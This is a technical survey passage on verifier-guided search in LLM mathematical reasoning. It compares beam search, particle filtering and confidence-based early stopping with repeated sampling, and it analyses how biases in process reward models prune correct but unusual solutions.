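The experiments used two types of verifier. An outcome value model (OVM) estimates how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct final answer. It was trained on 50 to 100 of the policy's own solutions per problem, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step is correct. It was trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of solutions with step-by-step labels. Both verifiers started as copies of the policy.

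Yu and colleagues used beam search over reasoning steps, keeping the best b of K candidates at each step. In the main experiments K/b was 8, so each surviving candidate got eight new continuations. They compared the b solutions each search returned with b independent attempts, using pass@k with k = b, averaged over three runs.

### The crossover

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search with one returned solution had a solve rate over 20 percentage points higher than a single attempt. At 16 solutions it was behind repeated sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at 4 solutions. At 32, it led OVM-guided search by about 20 points and PRM-guided search by nearly 30.

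The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For the last two rows, the training data contained no problems at the level tested.

| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
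| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the OVM, guided search's deficit at 32 solutions grows with each difficulty level. With the PRM, it grows up to level 4 and is slightly smaller at level 5, perhaps because repeated sampling also solves fewer of the hardest problems and so can't build as large a lead. The deficit is therefore largest on hard problems, where most attempts fail and developers most want guided search to help.

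Guided search generates about eight times as many tokens per returned solution as repeated sampling, so comparing equal numbers of solutions favours guided search. With the same compute, repeated sampling could make about eight attempts for each solution the search returns. But pass@k favours repeated sampling, because it assumes that something will pick out the correct answer. This is realistic for theorem proving and code generation, as Yu and colleagues point out, and for reinforcement learning with a checker. A user with no checker may still prefer one good answer from a guided search to 32 unsorted ones.

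A simplified example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. At least one of 32 attempts then succeeds 97% of the time. Suppose a guided search makes five cuts, each with a 10% risk of discarding every prefix that could still lead to the answer. It can succeed at most 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. That limit is far above the success rate of one attempt, but nine attempts are enough to exceed it. A wider beam lowers the risk at each cut, so guided search improves with sample size, but in these experiments it improved more slowly than repeated sampling.

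### Where the valid prefixes go

Yu and colleagues attribute guided search's deficit to the verifier's choices. They examined OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. To test whether a prefix could still succeed, they had the policy complete it 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and they called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They classed a failed search as a generation failure if the policy had produced no valid prefix at some step, and as a selection failure if valid prefixes existed but the verifier kept none of them. Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of all failures, depending on the policy and the problems.

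These figures are shares of failed searches, so they don't show how often the verifier wrongly rejects a prefix. A prefix also counts as valid even if only one of its 16 completions succeeds. A single attempt continued from such a prefix would usually fail, so pruning it would usually not lose a correct answer. Sixteen completions can also miss a usable prefix. If completions from a prefix succeed 2% of the time, all 16 will fail 72% of the time.

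Yu and colleagues also tested the first pruning step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid prefix, but the number of problems for which the verifier kept one barely rose and sometimes fell. Keeping 16 prefixes narrowed this gap but didn't close it. In full searches with a fixed beam, extra candidates also didn't help and sometimes reduced the number of solved problems. The verifier most often discarded every valid prefix where valid prefixes made up the smallest share of the candidates.

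*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains mathematically why a search easily loses a rare valid prefix. It models a score as the true value plus a bounded bias and independent, normally distributed noise. Suppose one valid prefix has an expected score that is higher than each rival's by two standard deviations of the noise. Noise lowers its score half the time, and any rival with noise above two standard deviations then beats it. The probability that at least one rival has such noise is 2.3% with one rival, 15% with 7 and 77% with 63. A search that keeps only the top candidate therefore loses the valid prefix at least 7% of the time with 8 candidates and at least 38% with 64.

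A wider beam would reduce this risk. Joo and Klabjan instead change the selection rule to balance high scores against diversity among the surviving prefixes. They report that this improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, without retraining the PRM.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to draw the survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores, which raised the chance of keeping a valid prefix, when one existed, by up to 12 points. The second was to let the policy finish each candidate once and rank the candidates by the OVM's scores for the complete solutions. This helped by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the OVM scored whole solutions more accurately than prefixes. But finishing every candidate uses the computation that pruning is meant to save.

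### Later comparisons

Later work supports a weaker version of the result. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a newer 7-billion-parameter policy and its matching PRM, both from the Qwen2.5-Math family, on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 with the PRM averaged 72.7% accuracy, against 71.9% for the better of two versions of beam search. The difference was not statistically significant, but the search methods generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight samples was correct for 79.8% of problems, so both methods missed answers that the policy could find.

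The PRM's scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search that kept only the top candidate did no better with 20 candidates per step than with 6, much as Yu and colleagues had found with larger candidate pools. Cinquin and colleagues did not test wide beams, so their results do not show whether this newer PRM would also fall far behind plain sampling at 32 solutions.

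Other results limit how far the finding extends. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), widening a PRM-guided beam from 1 to 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points for three policies. When the policy's own perplexity was the score, the same change had no effect on one policy and lowered accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two, so the quality of the score matters a great deal. But a width of 4 is within the range where Yu and colleagues often found guided search ahead, and these results compare it with a narrower beam, not with repeated sampling.

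*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports tests of guided search on open-ended tasks, with a prompted language model as the verifier. Results improved with every increase in budget, up to 20 candidates per step with 5 kept. Most of these searches also beat a single direct answer, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse than a direct answer on a set of science questions, particularly with small budgets. Guided search therefore does not necessarily fall behind at large sample sizes for every task and verifier, but these budgets are too small to rule that out.

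### Labels from completions

A verifier can lose some kinds of correct reasoning more often than others. One likely cause is the way many PRMs get their labels. Human annotation is expensive, so the method behind the Math-Shepherd dataset, published in 2023, replaces annotators with a language model, often called the completer. As *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes it, the completer continues a solution n times from a given step, and the step's estimated quality is the share of completions that reach the right answer:

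q = (number of correct completions) / n

A soft label is the fraction of a step's completions that succeed. A hard label is a yes or no, and usually marks the step correct if at least one completion succeeds. The number of completions per step is small because each step needs its own set. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used about 23,000 GPU-hours to label almost a million steps with eight completions each.

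An invented example is the problem of finding the smallest value of √(x² + 1) + √((x − 3)² + 9). A conventional attempt begins by differentiating. An unusual one treats the two roots as the distances from (x, 0) to (0, 1) and (3, −3). The sum is smallest when the three points lie on a straight line, so the answer is the distance between the two fixed points, which is 5. If the completer finishes the calculus prefix correctly in seven completions out of eight, but the geometric prefix in only one out of eight, their soft labels are 0.875 and 0.125, even though both prefixes are correct. A PRM that learns these labels will rank the geometric prefix below the calculus one, and the search will prune it.

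Hard labels reduce the gap but do not remove it. In this example, both prefixes are labeled "correct" because each has at least one successful completion. But if the geometric prefix has a true success rate of one in eight, all eight completions fail 34% of the time and the prefix is labeled "incorrect", which almost never happens to the calculus prefix. Over many similar examples, a PRM would learn a score of about 0.66 for geometric openings and nearly 1 for calculus openings, so a beam with too few slots for both would still drop the geometric one.

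*SCAN* compared such labels with human annotations of 3,400 solutions. The labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the completer seldom solved. To correct for weak completers, the SCAN method divides some soft labels by the completer's overall success rate on the problem. This helps when a whole problem is hard, but both prefixes in the example belong to the same problem, so their labels are divided by the same number. If the success rate is 0.5, the calculus label rises to its maximum of 1, while the geometric label rises only to 0.25.

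*Athena* (2025) labels steps with a weak and a strong completer and keeps only the labels on which they agree. If only the strong one can finish the geometric solution, the PRM's training data omits that step. This avoids training the PRM to reject the step but gives it no evidence that the step is right.

The effect of even a slight preference for familiar steps can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a toy task in which a policy writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and every string without a *c* succeeds. The verifier overrates a prefix by a small fraction ε whenever its last letter is *a*. A sampler that follows these scores picks *a* slightly too often, and over H letters the distribution of its strings drifts from the correct one by order ε√H, until the two hardly overlap. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 letters, an average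 string has about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations. A beam search that keeps only the top-scoring prefixes would distort the output more, because it would discard every prefix ending in *b* whenever enough prefixes ending in *a* were available. Every remaining string would still succeed, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the loss.

### Whether pruning the unusual route is a mistake

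The PRM's low score for the geometric prefix can be defended as accurate, because this policy fails seven times out of eight from there. That defence holds if the same policy continues and the search needs only one correct answer. Eight continuations of the calculus prefix would almost certainly include a correct one, so the search loses almost nothing by dropping the geometric prefix.

The defence fails when a stronger model continues the prefix. That model might finish the geometric solution every time, but the PRM's score still reflects what the original completer could do. According to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), labels from completions depend heavily on which model writes the completions. Yu and colleagues' PRM was trained on an existing dataset, while their OVM was trained on the policy's own solutions. This mismatch may help explain why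 the PRM did worse on MATH, but it cannot fully explain it, because at 32 solutions on GSM8K the PRM's deficit was smaller than the OVM's. Yu and colleagues suspect noisy and missing labels in the dataset.

Reinforcement learning is meant to change the policy, and a few rewarded successes might teach it to finish the geometric solution reliably. If the verifier always prunes the geometric prefix, the policy never trains on those successes. The verifier's low value for that prefix was accurate when the labels were made, but pruning prevents the training that could have raised it.

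Pruning is also a mistake when only an unusual route works. Suppose that on another problem every calculus attempt fails, while a geometric one succeeds once in eight. An exact value model would score the geometric prefix higher. But a PRM generalises from other problems, where calculus openings earned high labels and geometric ones low labels, so it may score the calculus prefix higher. If one in ten of the policy's attempts starts with geometry, 32 independent attempts will include a correct solution about a third of the time, while a search that prunes every geometric opening will never find one.

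*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, suggests that rare correct answers are often worth keeping. Even on questions the model got right in at most 10% of samples, its correct solutions almost always reached the answer through valid logical steps rather than luck. However, Zhang and colleagues found more reasoning errors behind correct answers as problems became harder.

### Wrong steps that pass

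Completion-based labels can also rate a faulty step as good, because a strong completer may correct the error and reach the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how one such success can cause every step in the prefix to be labeled correct. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) suggests this may be why PRMs accept solutions with missing or shuffled steps, since a strong model can fill the gaps or restore the order.

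*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) finds that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, which it calls overcrediting. It traces this partly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, a large human-labeled dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a solution with many correct steps can still contain an error. A PRM that learns from each label separately can do well by calling most steps correct.

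They measured the effect on *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM, accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones.

To reduce overcrediting, Agrawal and colleagues developed a training method called PRISM. It gives the PRM pairs of possible next steps for the same prefix, one right and one wrong, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to their scores. That loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so calling both steps correct does not reduce it. About 26,000 pairs come directly from PRM800K. PRISM creates the rest without new human labels by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step because it comes too early. Training uses about 220,000 pairs in total, starting with the easier ones. PRISM reduced the share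 of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but increased the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

The early-step pairs could worsen the bias against unfamiliar routes. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a solution to a quadratic equation that states the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. The statement may be true, but PRISM trains the PRM to score it low at that point. A solution with an unusual shortcut also reaches a result earlier than expected, so it might get a low score too. They did not test shortcuts separately from other correct steps, so it is unknown whether shortcuts account for any of the extra rejections.

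### What each error costs

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones. They support this with a theorem about best-of-N with a verifier that either accepts or rejects each complete answer. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and α the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then as N grows, the probability of returning a correct answer approaches

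p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this limit is 34%, no matter how many answers the policy samples. If the verifier instead sometimes rejects correct answers but never accepts wrong ones, the probability still approaches 1, but more slowly.

The asymmetry is weaker when a verifier makes both errors, as real ones do. If β is the probability of rejecting a correct answer, the same reasoning gives a limit of

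p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

Rejecting half of the correct answers (β = 0.5) lowers the limit in the example from 34% to 21%, the same as doubling α would. The verifier affects the limit only through the ratio α / (1 − β), the rate at which it accepts wrong answers divided by the rate at which it accepts right ones. If PRISM's step-level rates applied to whole answers, this ratio would fall from 0.72 to 0.54, so the trade would still help best-of-N.

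The theorem does not cover pruning, where a solution has to pass many checks. If a search stops an attempt at the first step the PRM rejects, and the PRM's errors at different steps are independent, then with the original Qwen PRM a correct ten-step solution survives 65% of the time and one with a single wrong step survives 47% of the time. With PRISM, the figures are 26% and 14%. A larger share of the surviving solutions is correct with PRISM, but fewer than half as many correct solutions survive. When only one of many attempts at a problem is correct, that loss could outweigh the improvement.

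Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, so overrating a wrong prefix can push out a correct one, even if the correct one was scored accurately. Overrating can thus cause the selection failures that Yu and colleagues observed. If the beam has room for both prefixes, keeping the wrong one only wastes compute, provided that the correct answer can be identified at the end.

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, PRISM improved guided beam search on competition mathematics and programming problems by up to 22%, so reducing overcrediting helped more than the extra rejections hurt. But the PRM also weighted the votes that decided the final answer, so part of the gain may come from better selection among finished solutions.

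### Scores for alternative correct solutions

Comparing a verifier's scores for common and uncommon correct solutions to the same problem would directly measure the loss of unconventional reasoning. The closest available test is a small part of the PRMBench benchmark. Song and colleagues used QwQ, a reasoning model, to generate alternative solutions to problems that already had a correct one, then removed the incorrect solutions. A PRM should accept every step in the 165 that remained.

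Fourteen PRMs averaged 95.3 out of 100 on these solutions, close to the human score of 96.2. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data scored lowest, at 86.1, and the small Skywork model scored 91.1. Cheshmi and colleagues used these two PRMs for early rejection. The Math-Shepherd model's low score fits the concern about completion-based labels, but it could equally reflect a weaker model or noisier data.

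The high average is some evidence against a strong general bias, but little evidence about rare methods. Song and colleagues selected the alternative solutions for correctness, so many may use common methods. A PRM can also do well on this test by accepting almost everything. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 99.8 on the alternative solutions but identified only 13.0% of wrong steps elsewhere in the benchmark. In addition, the test checks whether each step's score passes a threshold, whereas a beam search ranks prefixes against each other. A PRM that gives the geometric opening 0.7 and the calculus opening 0.95 would accept both here, but a search that keeps only one would still prune the geometric opening.

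The claim that learned verifiers discard correct but unfamiliar solutions is inferred from how their labels are made, not from measurements of how often this happens. A direct test would group correct solutions by method, estimate how often the policy uses each method, and compare how the verifier ranks their prefixes. Having both the original policy and a stronger one complete the rejected prefixes would then show which rejections lose a correct answer now and which would do so only after the policy improved.

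## Particle filtering: discarding at random in proportion to the score

A beam search drops every prefix that ranks just below its cut-off, even if the verifier has underrated it only slightly. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cut-off with random sampling, in which every prefix can survive and a higher score makes survival more likely. The paper gives a real example in which a PRM scored the first step of a correct solution below the first step of a wrong one, so a search that kept only the higher-scored step would have lost the correct solution. Yu and colleagues had already found that choosing survivors at random made their guided search more likely to keep a valid prefix.

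The method adapts particle filtering, a statistical technique for estimating a hidden process from noisy observations. The particles are the candidate prefixes, and the PRM's scores are the noisy observations.

### One round

Each round starts with N prefixes, and the policy extends each by one reasoning step. The PRM scores the results, and the filter divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get the prefix's weight. It then draws N times with replacement, picking each prefix with probability equal to its weight. The drawn prefixes, including duplicates, start the next round. Copies of a prefix soon diverge because the policy samples the next step separately for each one.

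Suppose four prefixes have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-two selection always drops the last two. A particle filter instead draws four times with replacement, in proportion to score, so the third prefix survives with probability 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, and the fourth survives about 19% of the time. However, the filter also drops the best prefix in about 6% of rounds, which top-two selection never does.

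The expected number of copies of a prefix is its score divided by the average score. For the third prefix, this is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. If a correct route scores 60% of the average in five successive rounds, its expected number of copies falls to 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. A correct route can therefore survive an occasional low score, but it rarely survives persistently low scores.

The filter refills the set to N prefixes after every round, so it generates about as many tokens as N complete attempts. It moves compute from weak prefixes to strong ones, and it saves compute only if it reaches a given accuracy with fewer attempts. Random selection is also useful in training, where an update can give more weight to rollouts that were unlikely to survive.

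The published algorithm draws from a softmax of the weights, which makes the probabilities proportional to e^w instead of w. A softmax of the four scores above gives probabilities of 32%, 26%, 22% and 20%, so the PRM would have little influence. Taking the logarithms of the scores first gives exactly the proportional draw.

### Against beam search and best-of-N

Puri and colleagues, who presented the method at NeurIPS 2025, compared it with other methods at a budget of 32 generations per problem, including DVTS, a version of beam search that explores several separate trees in parallel. Every method in the table used scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for MATH-500 and the number solved for AIME 2024.

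| Policy | Benchmark | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 79.3 |
| | AIME 2024 | 1 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 4 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
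| | AIME 2024 | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Particle filtering came first in every row. On MATH-500, it led best-of-N by 2.8 to 11.5 points but beam search by only 0.8 to 3.1 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 to 2 points. On AIME, it led beam search by one to three problems.

Puri and colleagues also claim that particle filtering's accuracy grows 4 to 16 times faster with compute than that of search methods. To match particle filtering at a budget of 8, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage also appeared outside mathematics, although the PRM was trained mainly on mathematical reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, particle filtering answered 84.2% of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for beam search and 80.9% for best-of-N.

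*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later reported less favourable results for particle filtering. The tests used the same PRM with two Qwen2.5 policies, on 128 problems from each of four mathematics benchmarks. Plain particle filtering beat beam search in four of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Four of the paper's authors also worked on *Rollout Roulette*, so they had little reason to understate the original method's performance.

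On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with particle filtering scored 60.2% in this comparison and 79.3% in the earlier one. Giannone and colleagues used a deliberately strict answer checker and a subset of the problems. Choices like these may have affected accuracy far more than the choice between particle filtering and beam search did.

### What the guarantee covers

Particle filtering comes with a mathematical guarantee about the distribution it samples from. In that distribution, the probability of a complete solution x is

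P(x) ∝ p(x) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here p(x) is the probability that the policy writes x unaided, and r_t is the PRM's score after step t. Puri and colleagues state as a theorem that the weighted share of correct solutions among the particles equals, on average, the accuracy of sampling from P.

The guarantee's value therefore depends on how accurate the scores are. If a PRM underrates geometric openings, P assigns too little probability to geometric solutions, and adding particles only brings the output closer to that biased distribution.

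The theorem is also too strong as stated. With a single particle, every draw returns the same prefix, so the output is an ordinary attempt by the policy and the scores have no effect. The filter approaches P only as the number of particles grows. The accuracies in the table come from returning the finished solution that the reward model scores highest, which the theorem does not cover.

Even exact scores can give the wrong distribution if they measure value. Suppose a policy is equally likely to start with calculus or geometry, and succeeds in seven out of eight attempts that start with calculus but only one out of eight that start with geometry. Geometric solutions then make up 12.5% of its successful attempts. If the verifier scores each opening at its exact value and each finished solution at 1 or 0, the geometric solutions' share of P is only 2%, because the geometric opening is penalized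 once by its low score and again by its frequent failures.

Weighting each prefix by the ratio of its new score to its previous one would solve this problem, because the intermediate scores cancel. Multiplying the scores makes more sense for a verifier of step correctness, because each score can represent the probability that one more step is right.

A beam search can also fail with exact values when rewards are graded. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the policy writes random bits. In a version with 20 bits, every string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1/1,024. A beam search ranks prefixes that start with 1 higher, so even a beam that keeps 512 prefixes has dropped every one that starts with 0 by the tenth bit. Suppose a sampler instead picks each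 bit in proportion to the policy's probability times the exact value. It starts with 0 a third of the time, and whenever it does, it earns the full reward of 1.

This cannot happen when every answer is either right or wrong. At least one next step then has a value at least as high as the current prefix's, so a search that considers every possible next step and follows the highest exact value will reach a right answer if one exists. On mathematics problems with a single correct answer, the main reasons to select at random are therefore that the scores contain errors and that a search can try only a limited number of next steps.

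### Copies of one ancestor

Drawing with replacement reduces diversity even when the PRM scores all prefixes equally. Any two prefixes in the new set are copies of the same old one with probability 1/N. The probability that they still descend from different starting prefixes after t rounds is

(1 − 1/N)^t

For 32 prefixes and 50 rounds, this is 20%. Unequal scores speed up the loss. All 32 solutions may end up descending from one early prefix, and if that prefix contains a mistake that the policy doesn't correct, they all fail. The filter cannot recover lost routes because it only copies prefixes still in the set.

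Giannone and colleagues call this loss particle impoverishment and measure it with the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single prefix has all the weight. For the four prefixes in the earlier example, it is 2.7. On AIME 2025, runs with a higher effective sample size relative to N tended to be more accurate. The correlation alone doesn't show that diversity caused the accuracy.

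They blame overconfident early scores. On 128 MATH-500 problems, the PRM tended to score prefixes of 1,000 tokens above their estimated probability of leading to a correct answer. The damage comes from large differences between early scores that are poor predictors of whether the final answer is correct. Overrating every prefix by the same factor would do no harm in a proportional draw, because the factor cancels when the filter computes the weights.

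Their remedy, Entropic Particle Filtering, makes the odds more equal when diversity is low. It divides the scores by a temperature before the softmax:

temperature = (N / ESS) × (1 − t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The method applies this temperature only in the first half of a run, and only when ESS is at most half of N, so the temperature is never below 1. For example, if four prefixes have weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the ESS is 1.4 and the temperature at the start is about 2.9. The weights become roughly 0.47 for the strongest prefix and 0.18 for each of the others, which raises each weak prefix's chance of surviving the round from 19% to 54%. But evening out the weights also changes the distribution that the filter samples from, so the original guarantee no longer applies unless later weights compensate.

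Giannone and colleagues also replace the independent draws with systematic resampling, which uses one random number to place N evenly spaced draws. The number of copies of each prefix differs from its expected number by less than one, so every prefix survives if all the scores are equal. In the example with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the first prefix always gets exactly two copies, and the third survives 60% of the time instead of 48%.

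With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Entropic Particle Filtering raised accuracy on the MATH-500 subset from 60.2% to 66.4%, a gain of eight problems out of 128. On the two hardest of the four benchmarks, it gained one to three problems with either policy, and on GSM8K it gained none. Giannone and colleagues expected larger benefits on AIME, where solutions have many more steps. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, their method beat plain particle filtering at every budget from 2 to 32 particles.

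The filter can optionally look one step ahead. The policy generates a trial next step for each prefix, the PRM scores it, and the filter multiplies the prefix's weight by that score before discarding the trial step. This gives the PRM more text to judge, but requires generating one extra step per prefix in each round that uses the lookahead.

Splitting the particles into separate groups is a simpler way to preserve diversity, because a high score in one group cannot displace prefixes in another. On 100 MATH-500 questions with Llama-3.2-1B, Puri and colleagues found that several independent groups of 16 particles gave better results overall than one large group with the same total budget.

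*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) applies particle filtering without a learned verifier, using the entropy of the policy's own predictions as the score. Entropy is noisier than a calibrated reward model's scores, and one brief drop in it could make the whole set collapse onto a flawed path. The method therefore rescales the weights as it goes and intervenes when it detects an imminent collapse.

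### How small errors accumulate

A verifier's errors have more chances to affect the result when solutions are longer. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse this for the sampler in the bit-string example. This sampler picks each next token in proportion to the policy's probability times the estimated value of the resulting prefix. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the values are exact, the sampler's output has the same distribution as the policy's successful attempts.

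They then assume that every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. This is a strong assumption, because it allows no badly misjudged prefix anywhere. They prove that the sampler can still go wrong. For answers of H tokens, there are tasks and verifiers for which the distance between the actual and the correct distribution is at least of the order of

min(ε√H, 1)

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers, so 1 means no answer is possible under both. The proof uses the toy task with the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where the excess of *a*'s grows in proportion to H but the natural variation in their number grows only with √H. To keep ε√H constant when answers become 100 times longer, the verifier's relative error must be 10 times smaller. At 10,000 tokens, an error of 1% makes ε√H equal to 1.

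This is a worst-case result, and many verifiers with errors of this size may do less damage. Errors do not accumulate if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward, because the sampler then produces the correct distribution for that reward. But learning to estimate each prefix's value separately does not ensure that a verifier's estimates are consistent in this way.

A verifier can also fail because its scores lag behind the output. In a second example, the policy writes random bits and the reward is the share of 1s. With exact values, the sampler would write a 1 about 73% of the time. If each score leaves out the latest bit, a 0 and a 1 in that position get the same score, and the sampler does no better than the unguided policy. A PRM whose score reflects a wrong step only after the next step is written has a similar weakness.

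Particle filtering may cope better with such delays. It compares whole prefixes, so a late low score can still reduce the copies of a faulty prefix in the next round, provided that loss of diversity has not removed every sound alternative from the set.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that sometimes deletes the latest token and tries again, with probabilities set by the scores. They prove that this prevents errors from accumulating, although VGB's running time grows at least with the square of the answer's length. They note that particle methods usually lack guarantees for a finite amount of compute, and leave open whether such methods could match VGB.

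## Cutting long chains of thought by hidden state or confidence

Most of the policies in the search experiments so far write fairly short solutions, in which each step builds on the one before. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. They try a route, abandon it, try another, and recheck earlier results, sometimes over tens of thousands of tokens. A wrong step is then weak evidence of failure, because the model may still correct it.

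*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model that shared their first 31,404 tokens. The task was to find the expected number of regions in a disk cut by two perpendicular diameters and 25 random chords. One attempt wrote about 3,300 more tokens and answered 203, because it left out the one region that exists before any cut. The other also reached 203, but then tested its method on the diameters alone, got three regions instead of four, and corrected the answer to 204. Because the attempts were identical up to the split, no score for the shared prefix could have distinguished them. A verifier of step correctness might also have pruned the successful attempt as soon as it wrote 203.

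The risk of wrongly rejecting a correct chain also grows with the number of checks, and so with the chain's length. A search that checks a 35,000-token chain every 200 tokens makes 175 decisions about it. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct chain, the chain has only a 17% chance of surviving them all.

### PRM-guided search on long chains

In *Reasoning Is Not a Race* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that PRM-guided beam search does not consistently beat methods without a PRM on long chains of thought. They attribute this to a decline in step quality. As the search goes deeper, the expected quality of a step either rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls from the start.

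Their remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, tries to detect the peak and end the search there. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a value is from the sample mean. The method uses local z-scores of the PRM's rewards, so it judges each reward relative to nearby ones rather than against a fixed threshold. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that it beat both standard PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks, with models of several sizes.

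The rule controls how long the search runs but does not make the PRM better at choosing between prefixes. Its premise is also about an average, and a single chain that explores a wrong route and then recovers could have two peaks. A rule that stopped at the first peak would end the search before the recovery.

Cinquin and colleagues, who tested shorter solutions, also have a result that suggests the problem lies in scoring unfinished text. Among their tree searches, a version of Monte Carlo tree search (which repeatedly extends promising branches) that used only the PRM's scores for finished solutions had the best average rank. Its lead over beam search was not statistically significant.

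A PRM is usually a large model, so running it on long chains takes a lot of compute. The policy itself provides two signals that take less compute to obtain: the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and its hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes those probabilities.

### Stopping when confidence drops

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, developed DeepConf, which stops chains without any learned verifier. It measures how sure the policy is at each position i:

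C_i = −(1/k) × [log P_i(1) + log P_i(2) + … + log P_i(k)]

Here P_i(1) to P_i(k) are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. Confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the other probabilities are then large and negative. With k = 4, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.46, while four probabilities of 0.25 give 1.39. The measure does not depend on which token the policy draws or on whether the text is correct.

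DeepConf averages this confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a chain by its lowest window. For each problem, the policy first completes 16 warm-up chains, which set the threshold. The cautious version sets it so that about 90% of these chains would pass, while the aggressive version lets only about 10% pass, so its threshold depends on the best one or two chains. Every later chain stops as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. DeepConf chooses the answer by a confidence-weighted vote among the finished chains, and stops sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the weight or the budget runs out.

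With a budget of 512 chains per problem, the aggressive version used 84.7% fewer tokens than plain majority voting for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT 2025, another competition, it used 64.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.6%. Across three models and four competitions, it lost accuracy in three of twelve comparisons, by at most 0.9 points. But the majority-voting baseline always ran all 512 chains, so part of the saving comes from ending the vote early rather than from cutting weak chains.

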